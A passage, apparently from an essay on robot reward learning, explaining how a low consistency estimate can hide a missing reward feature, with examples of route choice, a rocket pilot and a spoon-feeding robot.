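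A low consistency estimate can also mean that the person is careless. Suppose the robot's only feature is path length, and a person takes the longer of two routes on all ten trips. The best-fitting consistency is zero, the same as for someone who chooses by flipping a coin. But coin flips would pick the longer route all ten times only once in 1,024 attempts, so the pattern of errors suggests a missing feature, which can't be inferred from the consistency estimate alone. Armstrong's rocket pilot likewise looked systematically inefficient when the program had no feature for uncomfortable acceleration.

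Neither check would catch the mistake with the spoon. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can miss a gap in its features when its existing features explain the person's behaviour fairly well, and that this becomes more likely as the set of candidate rewards grows. They propose more varied input. The feeding robot would learn more from one comparison in which a person rejects a spoon behind the head than from any number of feedings from the front.
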